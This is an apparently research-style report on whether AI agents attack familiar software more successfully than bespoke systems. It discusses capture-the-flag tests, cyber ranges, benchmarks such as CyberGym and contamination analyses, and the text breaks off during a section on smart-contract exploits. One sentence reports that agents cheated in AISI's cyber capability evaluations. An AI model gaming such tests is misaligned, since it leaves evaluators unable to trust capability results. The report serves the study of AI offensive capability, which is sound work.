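# How prior familiarity with target software affects AI agents' ability to attack it

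## What it means for an AI agent to know its target

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent trying to break into a computer system starts with whatever it learned about the system's software in training. It may have learned a great deal about widely used software from source code, manuals, bug reports and published accounts of past break-ins, but possibly nothing about software that one organisation built for its own use.

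The size of this head start matters to anyone who has to act on a test result. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) notes that release decisions for the most advanced models increasingly rest on tests of attacking skill. Tests that use public flaws can expose agents to published advisories, exploits and fixes, so a high score may reflect skill, prior exposure or both. An organisation that runs in-house software also cannot tell whether a result on public software applies to its own.

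### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the public record

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions. Most describe, with small variations, a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat could exploit or trigger. This broad definition covers programming errors, badly chosen settings and accounts with more access than they need.

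An exploit is an input, a program or a series of actions that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants, such as reading a protected file. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, because the faulty code may never run in the owner's configuration, or the attacker may not control anything that reaches it.

The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities is the CVE List (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that different parties know they are discussing the same thing. According to CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each record holds the ID, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. The references often matter more than the record itself because they can lead to detailed technical accounts. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security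 Agency, counts more than 460 organisations authorised to issue CVE IDs and hundreds of thousands of catalogued vulnerabilities. The list covers flaws in components (software, firmware, hardware and services), so a mistake in how one company set up its own network will normally have no entry.

A flaw in the CVE catalogue is a known vulnerability. The software's maker has usually issued a patch, but systems without the patch remain exposed. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about when somebody finds or uses it. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also assign each CVE record a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of flaw types. The difference between a CVE number, which identifies one flaw, and a CWE number, which identifies a type, is much like the difference between remembering one vulnerability and understanding how such vulnerabilities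 arise.

### The agent and how evaluators score it

Heldt and colleagues describe an agent system as a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. The tools typically include a command line, a programming language and standard security programs. Some evaluators allow web access and others block it. The model's own knowledge is fixed and comes from training data that contain little or nothing after a date called the training cutoff. Saying that a model "knows" a product means only that it learned enough in training to produce accurate information about the product without looking anything up. Outsiders rarely see the training data of leading models, so researchers usually infer this knowledge from how much public material about the product exists.

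Evaluators test such agents in several formats. A capture-the-flag exercise is a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness to recover a secret string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, builds its ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain, and the agent starts from a foothold on the network. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing many models.

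Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, defines each test in *FrontierCyber*, its suite of attacks on real products, by an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system under attack, the objective is the security outcome that counts as success, and the configuration sets where the agent starts, what it has to work with and how long it may run. Irregular verifies success with a hidden value that becomes visible only if the agent achieves the outcome. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, the agent must produce an input that triggers a described flaw. The evaluators run that input on the program before and after its repair, and if it triggers the fault only in the unrepaired version, the agent has hit the right flaw.

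An agent's score depends on how evaluators count successes. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental model 50 newly written challenges and made 1,270 attempts in all. The model solved 12 challenges, or 24%, but succeeded in only 16% of attempts. The score also depends on how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the agent may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million on its ranges, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A recovered flag does not prove that the agent took the route the evaluators intended, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

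A score can also mislead when the model recalls a solution from its training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warns that success on some capture-the-flag challenges may come from published solutions in that data. This overlap between test and training data is called contamination. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote their challenges from scratch to avoid it.

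### Four kinds of knowledge

Contamination is the crudest of several ways an agent can know its target. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish it from the others. Suppose a ferry company runs its ticket website on Larch, a popular web framework. A web framework provides ready-made code for routine features such as logins and forms, so developers write only the code specific to their site. Larch is fictional, but like many real frameworks, it has public source code, a long manual, and CVE records for several dozen past flaws. An evaluator sets up a copy of the ferry company's server and tells an agent to read a protected file on it.

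In the simplest case, the site runs an old release of Larch with a published flaw, and the model's training data included a researcher's account of that flaw. The agent recognises the release, and the model recalls the details of the flaw. This is *instance recall*, remembering a particular flaw, exploit or benchmark answer. It can make an agent dangerous to every site that still runs the old release, but it is little evidence of what the agent would do where nobody has published the answer.

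Now suppose the company has installed every patch, so that no flaw the model remembers will work. The model still knows how Larch handles logins, which settings administrators tend to leave unchanged and which parts have needed repair repeatedly. This *product knowledge* covers how a product is built and configured and how it usually fails, but not the specific flaw being exploited. An agent that has it can start where flaws are more likely, and may find some that nobody knew about, including Larch's developers.

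*Technique knowledge* would still apply if the ferry company had written the whole site itself instead of using Larch. Websites mishandle user input in a limited number of recurring ways, whatever software they run on, and textbooks, courses and the CWE list describe these in general terms. A model that has learned them can apply that knowledge to a site it has never encountered in any form.

The agent can also learn about its target during the task. It may read Larch's source code, study the server's error messages, or try something harmless to see how the site responds. It may also search the web if the evaluator allows it. What it learns in these ways is *run-time knowledge*, and none of it has to be in the model beforehand.

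These kinds of knowledge are not always easy to separate. An agent that looks up a CVE record online ends up with the same facts as one that remembers it, but only the lookup works for flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. An agent might also remember an old flaw in Larch and look for the same mistake in neighbouring code. Under this report's definitions, that is product knowledge because the agent eventually uses a different flaw, even though the memory of a specific case prompted the search. Most successful attacks will draw on more than one kind of knowledge. Irregular similarly notes that success in tests on known vulnerabilities can combine reasoning, adaptation, exploit development and recall.

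Familiarity here means instance recall and product knowledge. It excludes technique knowledge, which helps against popular and home-made frameworks alike. Run-time knowledge can partly make up for the absence of the other kinds. Rodriguez and colleagues list the need for specialised knowledge among the obstacles a human attacker faces, along with time, effort and the difficulty of repeating the attack at scale. Training has already given an agent some of that knowledge about a familiar target, but the agent has to spend tokens and hours acquiring it for an unfamiliar one. Prior knowledge will therefore probably look more valuable under a tight token and time budget than under a generous one.

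The distinction also helps in judging how much a precaution achieves. Heldt and colleagues tested agents on flaws that had no public advisory or fix at the time. This should rule out instance recall of those flaws, but not product knowledge, because a well-known program can contain an undisclosed flaw. The researchers withhold the names of the software to protect undisclosed details, so readers cannot check how well known it is.

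### Familiar or bespoke, weak or hardened

Discussions of AI attacks often conflate how much the model could have learned about a target beforehand with how well the target resists attack. A familiar target has plentiful code, documentation or past flaws in the training data, while a bespoke system is software or a network that one organisation built for itself, with little or no public record. A hardened system has been configured and defended by its owners to resist attack, whatever components it uses. Familiarity and hardening vary independently, which gives four cases, since a familiar or bespoke target can be hardened or not.

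| | Weak | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An old release of a popular web framework, with published flaws, on a server that nobody maintains | A current smartphone with every update installed and all its built-in protections on |
| **Bespoke** | A booking system that a contractor wrote for one hotel chain, which no security tester has ever examined | A bank's in-house payment system, isolated from other networks, regularly tested and constantly monitored |

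People most easily forget the weak bespoke system, whose owner may feel safe because no outsider has the code or the manual. Keeping these private doesn't fix any flaws, and an agent with good technique knowledge may need neither. In a real example from the bespoke row, though with the models working for the defence, AISI staff spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for bad settings in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems that no public catalogue would have listed.

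A hardened system can still be familiar to a model, although readers tend to take "hardened" to mean "unlike anything the model has seen". AISI's Zero Energy range has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a network of Windows machines under Active Directory, Microsoft's very widely used system for managing accounts and access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI contrasting Zero Energy with an earlier range, The Last Ones. That contrast is between weak and strong defences and has no bearing on familiarity.

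Several AI companies also mention well-defended targets in their danger thresholds, the levels of capability at which they add safeguards, although almost all of these thresholds centre on how much a model helps human attackers. In the Frontier Model Forum's summary of them, OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and Meta to a corporate network with all patches installed. A second Meta threshold concerns critical zero-days in popular software that follows good security practice, which places it in the hardened familiar cell. The Forum acknowledges that there is limited agreement on what good practice means, so "hardened" is a loose label. Researchers can still study the effect of hardening separately from that of familiarity. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) varies the protections around each vulnerability but keeps the software, and therefore the agent's familiarity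 with it, the same.

Real systems rarely fit in one cell. The ferry company's ticket site is custom code built on a familiar framework, which runs on a familiar operating system. Because no one else has the same arrangement, an agent may know every part without knowing how they fit together.

### The causal question

The question is how much more often an agent succeeds against a familiar target than against an unfamiliar one of equal difficulty.

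Take a single target, such as Larch, and a single agent. Write S₁ for the agent's chance of success when the model's training data included the public record of Larch, and S₀ for its chance had that record been missing and everything else been the same. The advantage from familiarity is S₁ − S₀. The trouble is that any one model either saw the record or did not, so an evaluator normally observes only one of the two numbers. The obvious substitute is to compare popular targets with bespoke ones. The gap that this comparison yields has two parts:

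(average S₁ on popular targets − average S₀ on bespoke targets) = (average S₁ − average S₀, both on popular targets) + (average S₀ on popular targets − average S₀ on bespoke targets)

The first term on the right is the advantage from familiarity. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of targets for an agent with no prior knowledge of either. The raw gap equals the advantage only if the second term is zero.

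Suppose an agent succeeds against 30% of popular products and 50% of bespoke systems. Familiarity seems to hurt. But if the same agent would have managed only 10% of the popular products without their public record, familiarity was worth 20 percentage points, and a 40-point difference in difficulty hid it. (These figures are invented.)

There is good reason to expect such a difference. People have examined popular software far more thoroughly than bespoke software, and that work both makes the software better known and leads developers to fix its flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw in Larch, the public record gains a CVE entry and perhaps a long technical article, and Larch's developers remove the flaw. Future models can learn about Larch from each disclosure, but its current release has one fewer flaw to find. The flaws in the contractor's booking system have been neither published nor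 fixed.

Popular products differ from obscure ones in more than how familiar they are to the agent. Their source code is often public, so the agent can learn more about them at run time as well as in training, and attackers have had more reason to build ready-made tools for them. The number of CVEs recorded for a product is a poor guide to how flawed it is, since a high count may mean careless code or many people looking for flaws.

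Matching targets on difficulty is the natural remedy, but it is hard to measure difficulty without familiarity affecting the result. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge from properties that include the readability of the code, earlier security scrutiny, the agent's starting access and the strength of the protections, and its *Introducing SOLVE+* extends scoring to whole multi-stage attacks. Including earlier scrutiny helps, because it is the factor that makes popular software misleading. Irregular then adjusts its predictions based on models' results, which is sensible for ranking models but carries a risk for the causal question. If models find a target easy because they know it, the adjustment could record the target as easy and remove part of the advantage from the comparison. Ratings by human experts have a similar weakness, since experts also know popular products better.

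Heldt and colleagues tested three agent systems on 209 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and the systems produced successful attacks in 161 to 201 cases, or 77% to 96%. In their five nonpublic environments, where the systems ran generally newer models, average attack scores were between 0.19 and 0.60 out of 1. The missing public record alone can't be assumed to explain this difference, because the two sets also used different tasks and scoring. The disclosed set scored each attack as a pass or a fail and gave the agents diagnostics from the crash. The nonpublic set gave partial credit and used software that the researchers had chosen because they knew it well. Heldt and colleagues analyse the two sets separately.

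## Why knowing the software should help, and when it should not

Research outside AI hacking gives some idea of how much familiarity should help. Some studies measure what language models remember and how well they write code for unfamiliar libraries. The closest precedent in security is a 2010 study of how quickly people find flaws in new releases of popular software.

### How recall grows with repetition

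A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, so it gets the most practice on facts that many documents repeat. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this effect with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

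Questions about obscure facts might be harder in themselves, just as popular software might be harder to attack. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. For trivia, this comes close to directly measuring S₁ − S₀, the advantage from familiarity. The equivalent for hacking would be to train a capable model twice, once without any public record of a product such as Larch.

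Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied a stricter kind of memory, closer to instance recall. They gave models the opening of a passage from the training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens came out word for word. The share of passages reproduced this way rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, and by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose with the length of the opening. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A short question may therefore fail to bring out something the model has stored. An agent that opens a product's files gives the model a long prompt of this kind, so some of what looks like run-time knowledge may be memory triggered by the files.

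Those models are small and old by current standards, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers with a service that one of the researchers co-founded. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the quality of the references (from 0 to 1) with this equation:

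quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the equation gives a quality of 0.18 on a topic with 100 published works and 0.46 on one with 100,000. Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation. Because the study is correlational, it cannot show that frequency causes recall. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training data, reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact appears during training may also matter.

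*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what a model has stored and what it can retrieve. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest models, had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could retrieve 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones without thinking (working through intermediate text before answering). Thinking reduced that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

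For a leading model, then, the advantage of a popular product over an obscure public one may be mostly that the model can recall the facts more easily. This doesn't apply to bespoke systems. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and a model can't recall a private manual that was never in its training data, however long it thinks.

### Rare and private code

Remembering facts about software is only useful if the model can act on them. Researchers have studied this with programming libraries, each of which has an API (application programming interface), the set of functions that other programs can call and the rules for calling them. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, 2024) wrote 622 short tasks that each required one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and counted how often each function appeared in a large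 public collection of code. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a valid call 94% of the time for functions with more than 100 appearances, 79% for those with 11 to 100, and 39% for those with 10 or fewer. Adding documentation raised the last figure to 48%. The test checked only whether the call had the right form, so these figures probably overstate how often the code would have worked.

A private library normally never appears in a model's training data. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, tried to solve this problem by finding the right documentation and giving it to the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested how much documentation helps, using two libraries too recent for the models to have learned as substitutes for private ones. When they supplied exact specifications of every function each task required, DeepSeek-V3's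 first-attempt success rate on one of the libraries rose only from 30% to 39%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 36% to 44%. The models still often left out a necessary call or made it incorrectly. Further training on generated examples of the library in use raised success rates by 14 to 32 points compared with no help. Knowing a product therefore seems to include practice in using it as well as the facts found in a manual.

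The models in that comparison wrote their code in one attempt and could not run it. Agents can run theirs, and this changes the results a great deal. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took 80 simple programming problems that leading models solve perfectly in Python and posed them in deliberately strange languages that programmers rarely use. Scores fell to between 0% and 11%. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested agents on four of the same languages, giving them a workspace where they could run their programs. GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 11.3%. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the ability to run code may not explain the whole improvement.

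The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly, then tested and corrected those programs. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach for Brainfuck, a language with a handful of one-character commands, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. The agents had used skills learned elsewhere to make up for not knowing the language, much as knowing common techniques might help someone attack a custom-built website.

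The experiment was easier in two ways than a real attack on a bespoke system. The languages are public, so the models had probably seen at least a little of them, and every agent could experiment freely on a working copy. An outsider attacking a private payment system may have neither prior exposure nor a copy. The penalty for unfamiliarity also varied widely between agents, so quoting a single figure would be misleading. The same six agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of repairs to public Python projects, but the best and worst were 88 points apart on the unfamiliar languages.

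### The honeymoon after a software release

Security researchers asked a similar question about people before AI agents existed. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs. They combined these with records of more than 30,000 exploitable vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008.

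Ordinary bug reports arrive fastest just after a release and then tail off as developers fix the obvious faults. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, the wait for the first one would usually be shorter than the wait between the first and the second. Clark and colleagues called the wait for the first the honeymoon and compared the two:

honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first disclosed flaw) ÷ (days from first disclosed flaw to second)

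The ratio was above 1 in 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median ratio was 1.54, and the median honeymoon lasted 110 days. If people found flaws at random and at a constant rate, about half the ratios would be above 1 and the median would be about 1. The observed ratios were moderately higher than that, whereas experience with ordinary bugs predicts lower ones.

Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers need time to learn a new release. Their best evidence comes from the age of the faulty code. In 77% of cases, the first flaw disclosed in a release also affected earlier versions. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when it was inherited, as one would expect if attackers already knew the older code.

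However, the study did not measure what any attacker knew, and other explanations fit much of the data. A new release has few users at first, so attackers have less reason to target it. Clark and colleagues note that the first disclosure may draw other researchers to the product, which would shorten the wait for the second flaw even if nobody had learned anything about the code. The 77% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how much code each release inherited, since a minor update may change very little.

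In their comparison of open and closed software, the median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed ones, so public code did not obviously help attackers get started sooner. The products differ in many other ways, but the result supports the view that familiarity means more than having the source code.

People and AI agents can begin studying the new parts of a release only when they get hold of it. But the model behind an agent may already have learned from years of public discussion of the inherited parts, which few human attackers could have read in full. If Clark and colleagues are right about the cause, AI agents should shorten the honeymoon most for new versions of old, popular products and least for products written from scratch. Their lesson for developers was that reusing code has a security drawback and that making systems more diverse might restore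 some of the honeymoon.

### What a larger budget does to the advantage

How much a head start is worth depends on the cost of doing without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that breaking into the ferry company's server requires ten facts about the software it runs. The model recalls each fact with probability r, independently of the others, and the agent can find any missing fact by spending 2 million tokens on reading and experiments. The expected cost of discovery is then:

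10 × (1 − r) × 2 million tokens

This comes to 4 million tokens for a familiar product with r = 0.8 and 16 million for an unfamiliar one with r = 0.2. The chance of success depends on whether the agent can afford all the facts it happens to be missing. With a budget of 8 million tokens, for example, it succeeds if it is missing no more than four. The binomial distribution gives these chances:

| Token budget | Success at r = 0.8 | Success at r = 0.2 | Gap in percentage points |
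|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | under 0.1% | 11 |
| 4 million | 68% | under 0.1% | 68 |
| 8 million | 97% | 0.6% | 96 |
| 12 million | over 99% | 12% | 88 |
| 16 million | over 99% | 62% | 38 |
| 20 million | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A larger budget narrows the gap only after a certain point. Up to about 8 million tokens, extra budget mostly helps the agent attack familiar software, because it is still far from having the tokens it needs for unfamiliar software. Beyond about 10 million, its success rate on unfamiliar software catches up, and at 20 million familiarity no longer affects success, though it still saves tokens. An evaluator who tested only at 4 million and another who tested only at 20 million would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether familiarity affects the same agent's success. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, five times what the agent needs for the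 full attack without familiarity.

The example assumes that recall uses none of the budget and stays fixed, which is not quite right. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a thinking-optimised model has stored but cannot produce directly. An agent with a larger budget can therefore use part of it to raise r, which rises more for rare facts than for popular ones. For obscure public software, this would narrow the gap sooner than the table shows.

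A more serious weakness is the assumption that the agent can always find the facts it lacks. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of times agents could run their code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs, but the much weaker Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom regardless of the number of runs. Suppose the ferry company's attacker can find each missing fact only with probability 0.9, however many tokens it uses. Even with an unlimited budget, its chance of success is (r + 0.9(1 − r))¹⁰, which is 82% at r = 0.8 and 43% at r = 0.2, so more tokens can't close the gap. Whether more tokens can replace prior knowledge depends on the agent's skill and on how much it can learn from the target.

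The ten facts are also unlikely to be independent. One configuration file might reveal four of them, which would make the unfamiliar target easier to attack than the example implies. Models probably recall facts in clusters too, because a model that can recall how Larch handles logins was probably also trained on text about its default settings. Clustering makes results more uneven, with some attempts starting from almost complete knowledge and others from almost none.

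### When familiarity misleads

The example also assumes that what the model recalls is true. In the reference tests by Smith and colleagues, 72% of the references from the largest Llama model were fully correct, and 13% could not be matched to any real work. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. Most of the rest cited real papers but got a detail wrong, such as the year or the journal. These errors may be worse for an attacker than complete inventions, because the correct parts make the wrong detail believable. Code models make similar mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that they called functions that do not exist, especially where the real function was rare.

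False recall has to waste many tokens to cancel the advantage. At r = 0.8, the ferry company's attacker is missing two facts on average. Suppose the model fills each gap with a confident falsehood, but always recognises its gaps on the unfamiliar product. Each falsehood would have to waste 6 million tokens, three times the number needed to find a fact from scratch, before the familiar target took as many tokens as the unfamiliar one. That would be unusual in ordinary programming, where a call to a missing function fails at once. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the flaw may be absent or the agent may have made a small mistake in exploiting it, so an agent that trusts its memory may keep trying.

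A model may remember software accurately but from a different version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier research in which models used outdated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) observes that models often mix functions from different versions of a library in one piece of code. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of version-specific Python tasks, describes a coding assistant that failed on a task where the right function depended on the version, even though it could search the web. An agent attacking Larch would face the same difficulty if most of what the model had read concerned an older release. Knowledge of an older version can still help, because much of it remains true of the new one, as the inherited flaws in the 2010 study show.

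A custom system that resembles a popular one may be especially confusing for an agent. Smith and colleagues cite research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which facts that appear often in a model's training data suppress related facts that appear rarely. If the ferry company had rewritten Larch's login code for its own use, the agent might still assume that it behaves like the standard version. The studies of code libraries make this plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens in attacks, which would require testing recall on security tasks.

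Even perfect recall loses value once developers have fixed the published flaws and the easier ones near them. Yet the 2010 data suggest that many flaws survive scrutiny. Most of the first flaws that people found in new releases were already present in at least one earlier version. Clark and colleagues traced 61% of the vulnerabilities in Windows Vista to earlier editions of Windows, including some to Windows 2000, released seven years before Vista.

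## New flaws in familiar software: results before and after the training cutoff

Researchers keep disclosing new flaws in software that has long been in language models' training data. A model with a training cutoff in June 2024 may have been trained on the source code, manual and old bug reports of the video program FFmpeg, but not on an account of a flaw disclosed that December. Evaluators use this as a natural experiment, comparing an agent's success on the flaws in a benchmark that were disclosed before the model's cutoff with its success on those disclosed after. If the agent does much better on the earlier group, it may be recalling those flaws from training.

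### A large benchmark split by date

*CyberGym* offers the largest comparison of this kind. Its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs (fuzzing) and records which ones make them fail. It combines 1,368 flaws from an existing collection that ended in July 2024 with 139 newer ones, the latest from April 2025. Most are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. The projects include FFmpeg, OpenSSL and cURL, so the targets are familiar. For each task, the agent gets the unrepaired code and a description, typically about two dozen words long, and has up to 100 steps to trigger the flaw.

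For four of the models tested, more than 50 of the flaws postdated the cutoff:

| Model | Success on older flaws | Success on newer flaws | Older minus newer, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 | −9 to +5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | +4.1 | −1 to +7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 | −7 to +4 |
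| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 | −5 to +2 |

The intervals were calculated from the published counts using Newcombe's method, which works better with small counts than the usual formula. The researchers ran two significance tests on each model and found no significant difference for any of them.

Three of the models did very slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 did 4 percentage points worse on them, but it had only eight successes in that group, so chance could easily account for the gap. o4-mini, whose results are split at the same date, shows no such drop, although it solved few tasks overall because it often stopped early to ask for confirmation. The gap is still large for GPT-4.1, which solves fewer than 10% of tasks. If the gap were real, recall would account for about 40% of GPT-4.1's success on older flaws.

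Recall also has little to add in this test, because the description already gives the rough location and cause of the flaw, which is much of what a model would remember from a bug report. The agent still has to build the triggering input. The original inputs from OSS-Fuzz range from a few bytes to more than a megabyte, and a language model is unlikely to have memorised many of the long ones. Recall should matter more when the agent gets no description. In that version of the test, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of all tasks and in 5 of the 142 newer ones, also 3.5%. Five successes are too few to settle whether recall helps, but the equal rates give no hint that it does.

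None of the four models solved more than one task in eight. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. Evaluators can't simply repeat the before-and-after split with stronger models, because the benchmark's newest flaw dates from April 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a stated cutoff of June 2025, so every flaw in the benchmark predates it.

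### What 15 flaws a side can show

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a much smaller scale in *SEC-bench*, a benchmark of 200 known vulnerabilities from 29 open-source projects, each with a CVE number. To test for contamination, they picked 15 flaws from before the training cutoff and 15 from after it, and gave them to agents running GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both with 2023 cutoffs. The agents had to trigger each flaw in one task and repair it in the other.

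The models triggered almost none of the flaws. GPT-4o triggered one older flaw and no newer ones, and Haiku triggered none. In the repair task, GPT-4o fixed five older flaws and six newer ones, while Haiku fixed three and two. In both tasks, each model's counts for older and newer flaws differed by at most one. Lee and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.27), but they used a test designed for matched pairs, and the older flaws have no obvious counterparts among the newer ones.

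A test this small could hardly have found a difference. If an agent succeeds about 30% of the time in both groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 15 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 15) ≈ 0.33

That is 33 percentage points in either direction. Even if recall tripled an agent's success rate, from 15% on new flaws to 45% on old ones, the test would miss the difference more than half the time. Chance variation between runs makes differences even harder to detect. When Lee and colleagues ran one combination of agent and model five times, its success rate averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is more than the 6.7 points that one flaw contributes in a group of 15.

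Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 160 flaws on each side, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 645. Adding more old flaws, which are plentiful, would help only a little because new ones are scarce. With 15 new flaws and an unlimited supply of old ones, the margin would still be 23 points. In CyberGym too, precision depends mainly on the 88 to 142 newer flaws, and the other 1,400 or so add little.

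### Uncertain dates and changing difficulty

Both comparisons depend on knowing which flaws the model could have read about, and a training cutoff date shows this only approximately. People go on writing about a flaw for months or years after its disclosure, so a model trained soon afterwards may have seen only a line or two about it. Conversely, a bug report or fix may be public before the official disclosure. Lee and colleagues sorted flaws by CVE reservation date, which may not match the date when the details first appeared.

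Repairs for a single flaw can fall on both sides of a model's training cutoff. CyberGym reports 18 cases in which the official repair was incomplete. The developers of GDAL, a library for map data, needed three separate changes to fix one flaw. If the first change came before a model's cutoff and the last came after it, the flaw would count as new by date, although the model might already know most of the details.

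These errors make the advantage from recall look smaller than it is. Let *d* be the true advantage, *a* the share of "new" flaws that the model had in fact read about, and *b* the share of "old" flaws that left no usable trace in it. The expected difference between the groups is then:

*d* × (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, a true advantage of 20 points would show up as 8. *b* is probably large for CyberGym, because many OSS-Fuzz flaws have little written about them beyond an automatic bug report and a short note on the fix.

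The newer flaws may also be harder or easier to exploit than the older ones. Years of fuzzing tend to remove a project's easy flaws first, and if only harder ones remain, the agent will do worse on the newer group even if it remembers nothing about the older one. New code and newly added projects bring in fresh easy flaws, which could hide a real effect of recall. CyberGym checks for differences in difficulty by comparing the lengths of the original triggering inputs, since agents succeed only about 10% of the time when that input is longer than 100 bytes. The distribution of lengths is similar before and after the cutoff. This is some evidence that the groups are similarly difficult, but two inputs of equal length can require very different amounts of understanding.

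A stronger check would compare two models with different cutoffs. Based on the counts in the table, 54 of CyberGym's flaws became known after GPT-4.1's cutoff but before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If both models did worse on those 54 than on earlier flaws, the 54 are probably harder, but if only GPT-4.1 did worse, its recall of the earlier flaws is the likelier explanation.

### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

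A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and controls digital money, so the value of a successful attack can be measured in money. In a 2025 project with Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to attack a contract, using its source code and a private copy of the blockchain. It succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

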